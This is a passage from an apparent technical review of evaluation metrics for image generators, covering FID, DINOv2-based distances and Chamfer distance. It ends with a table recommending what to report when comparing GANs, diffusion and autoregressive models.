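| SiT-XL with REPA | 1.03 | 76 | 55.8 | 52.3 |

With REPA, FD-DINOv2 fell by 50% and FID by 41%. If REPA had only taught the model to suit DINOv2, FID should not have improved nearly as much, so most of the gain is probably real. The extra improvement on FD-DINOv2 could still be a small bias, but each model ran at its own default settings, so this comparison can't establish whether it is. A similar problem arises in pathology, where *HistoFID* (2026) tests whether the choice of network affects the evaluation, using a generator that takes one network's features as input.

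Vashist and colleagues tested Chamfer distance with Inception and four sizes of DINOv2, and it changed in the same way each time as the sample of real photographs grew, but they didn't rank the generators again with those networks. Their appendices use the same DINOv2 network throughout, varying only the number of neighbours and the scaling of the features, and contain no human study. The evidence that Chamfer distance ranks generators correctly is tests on altered photographs, example pictures and agreement with what researchers already believed, such as that GANs lack variety. The work on *CADMA* is a partial check by another team with a different formula. It also gives diffusion models better coverage than GANs on average (0.71 against 0.53), but it relies on DINOv2 features as well.

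Chamfer distance is therefore a useful check on a GAN's FID, especially because it measures fidelity and coverage separately. There isn't yet enough evidence for it to replace human judgement, and there is no evidence that it works for VAEs.

### What to report when comparing families

No single measure is reliable across different kinds of model, so a paper that claims one kind is better should report several measures, each able to detect a fault that the others don't.

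| What to report | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Each model's decoder loss, pretrained networks, guidance and sampling steps | Leaked features, or a hybrid presented as a purely likelihood-based model |
| FID for all models from one pipeline, with the reference set and number of images | Differences caused by resizing, compression or sample size |
| The same scores for real held-out photographs | Scores that look good or bad only because of k or the number of images |
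| A Fréchet or kernel distance on features that no model in the comparison trained on | A lead that exists only on Inception features |
| Separate scores for fidelity and coverage, at two values of k | A lead gained by giving up variety, or one that depends on k |
| Distances from generated images to training photographs and to equally many held-out ones | Copying |
| The spread of scores over several training runs, or at least several sets of samples | Differences due to chance |
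| A test with human raters | Faults that the feature networks do not register, such as blur |

The row of real photographs takes very little work to add, but it is often missing, including from the Chamfer benchmark. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), which compares a GAN with a diffusion model, includes a good version of this row. With every FID, it reports the FID between two batches of real scans of the same class and the FID between healthy and diseased scans, so readers can judge how large a difference in FID is for that kind of image.

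For the copying check, the training photographs and the held-out photographs should come from the same source and be equal in number. Images from a model that has learned to make new pictures should be about equally far from both sets. If they are clearly closer to the training photographs, a good Chamfer-Fidelity score is partly due to copying.

Researchers should choose the main measure before seeing any results, because with this many measures almost every model will score best on at least one. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) chose FID as its main measure in advance and added others. In some of its comparisons, FID and a second measure together predicted the severity of deliberately added faults better than FID alone. It also cautions that measures may disagree because they respond to different properties, without any of them being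 wrong.

Likelihoods are also worth reporting when all the models provide them for the same pixels, since this takes little extra work. Classification Accuracy Score is worth adding if the images will be used to train a classifier, because it directly measures how well they serve that purpose.

The benchmark supplies about half of this list for StyleGAN-XL and LlamaGen-L. StyleGAN-XL has the better FID, computed with a single pipeline, but leakage may explain that. LlamaGen-L has the better DINOv2 scores for both fidelity and coverage, at two values of k. The benchmark doesn't include LlamaGen-L's decoder loss, a test for copying or human ratings. The available results are enough to say that LlamaGen-L's images are closer to real photographs on DINOv2 features, and that StyleGAN-XL's lead on FID is not good evidence of better pictures. It is still unknown whether people would find LlamaGen-L's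 images more realistic, and the result for RQ-Transformer shows that DINOv2 scores can be wrong about this kind of pair.
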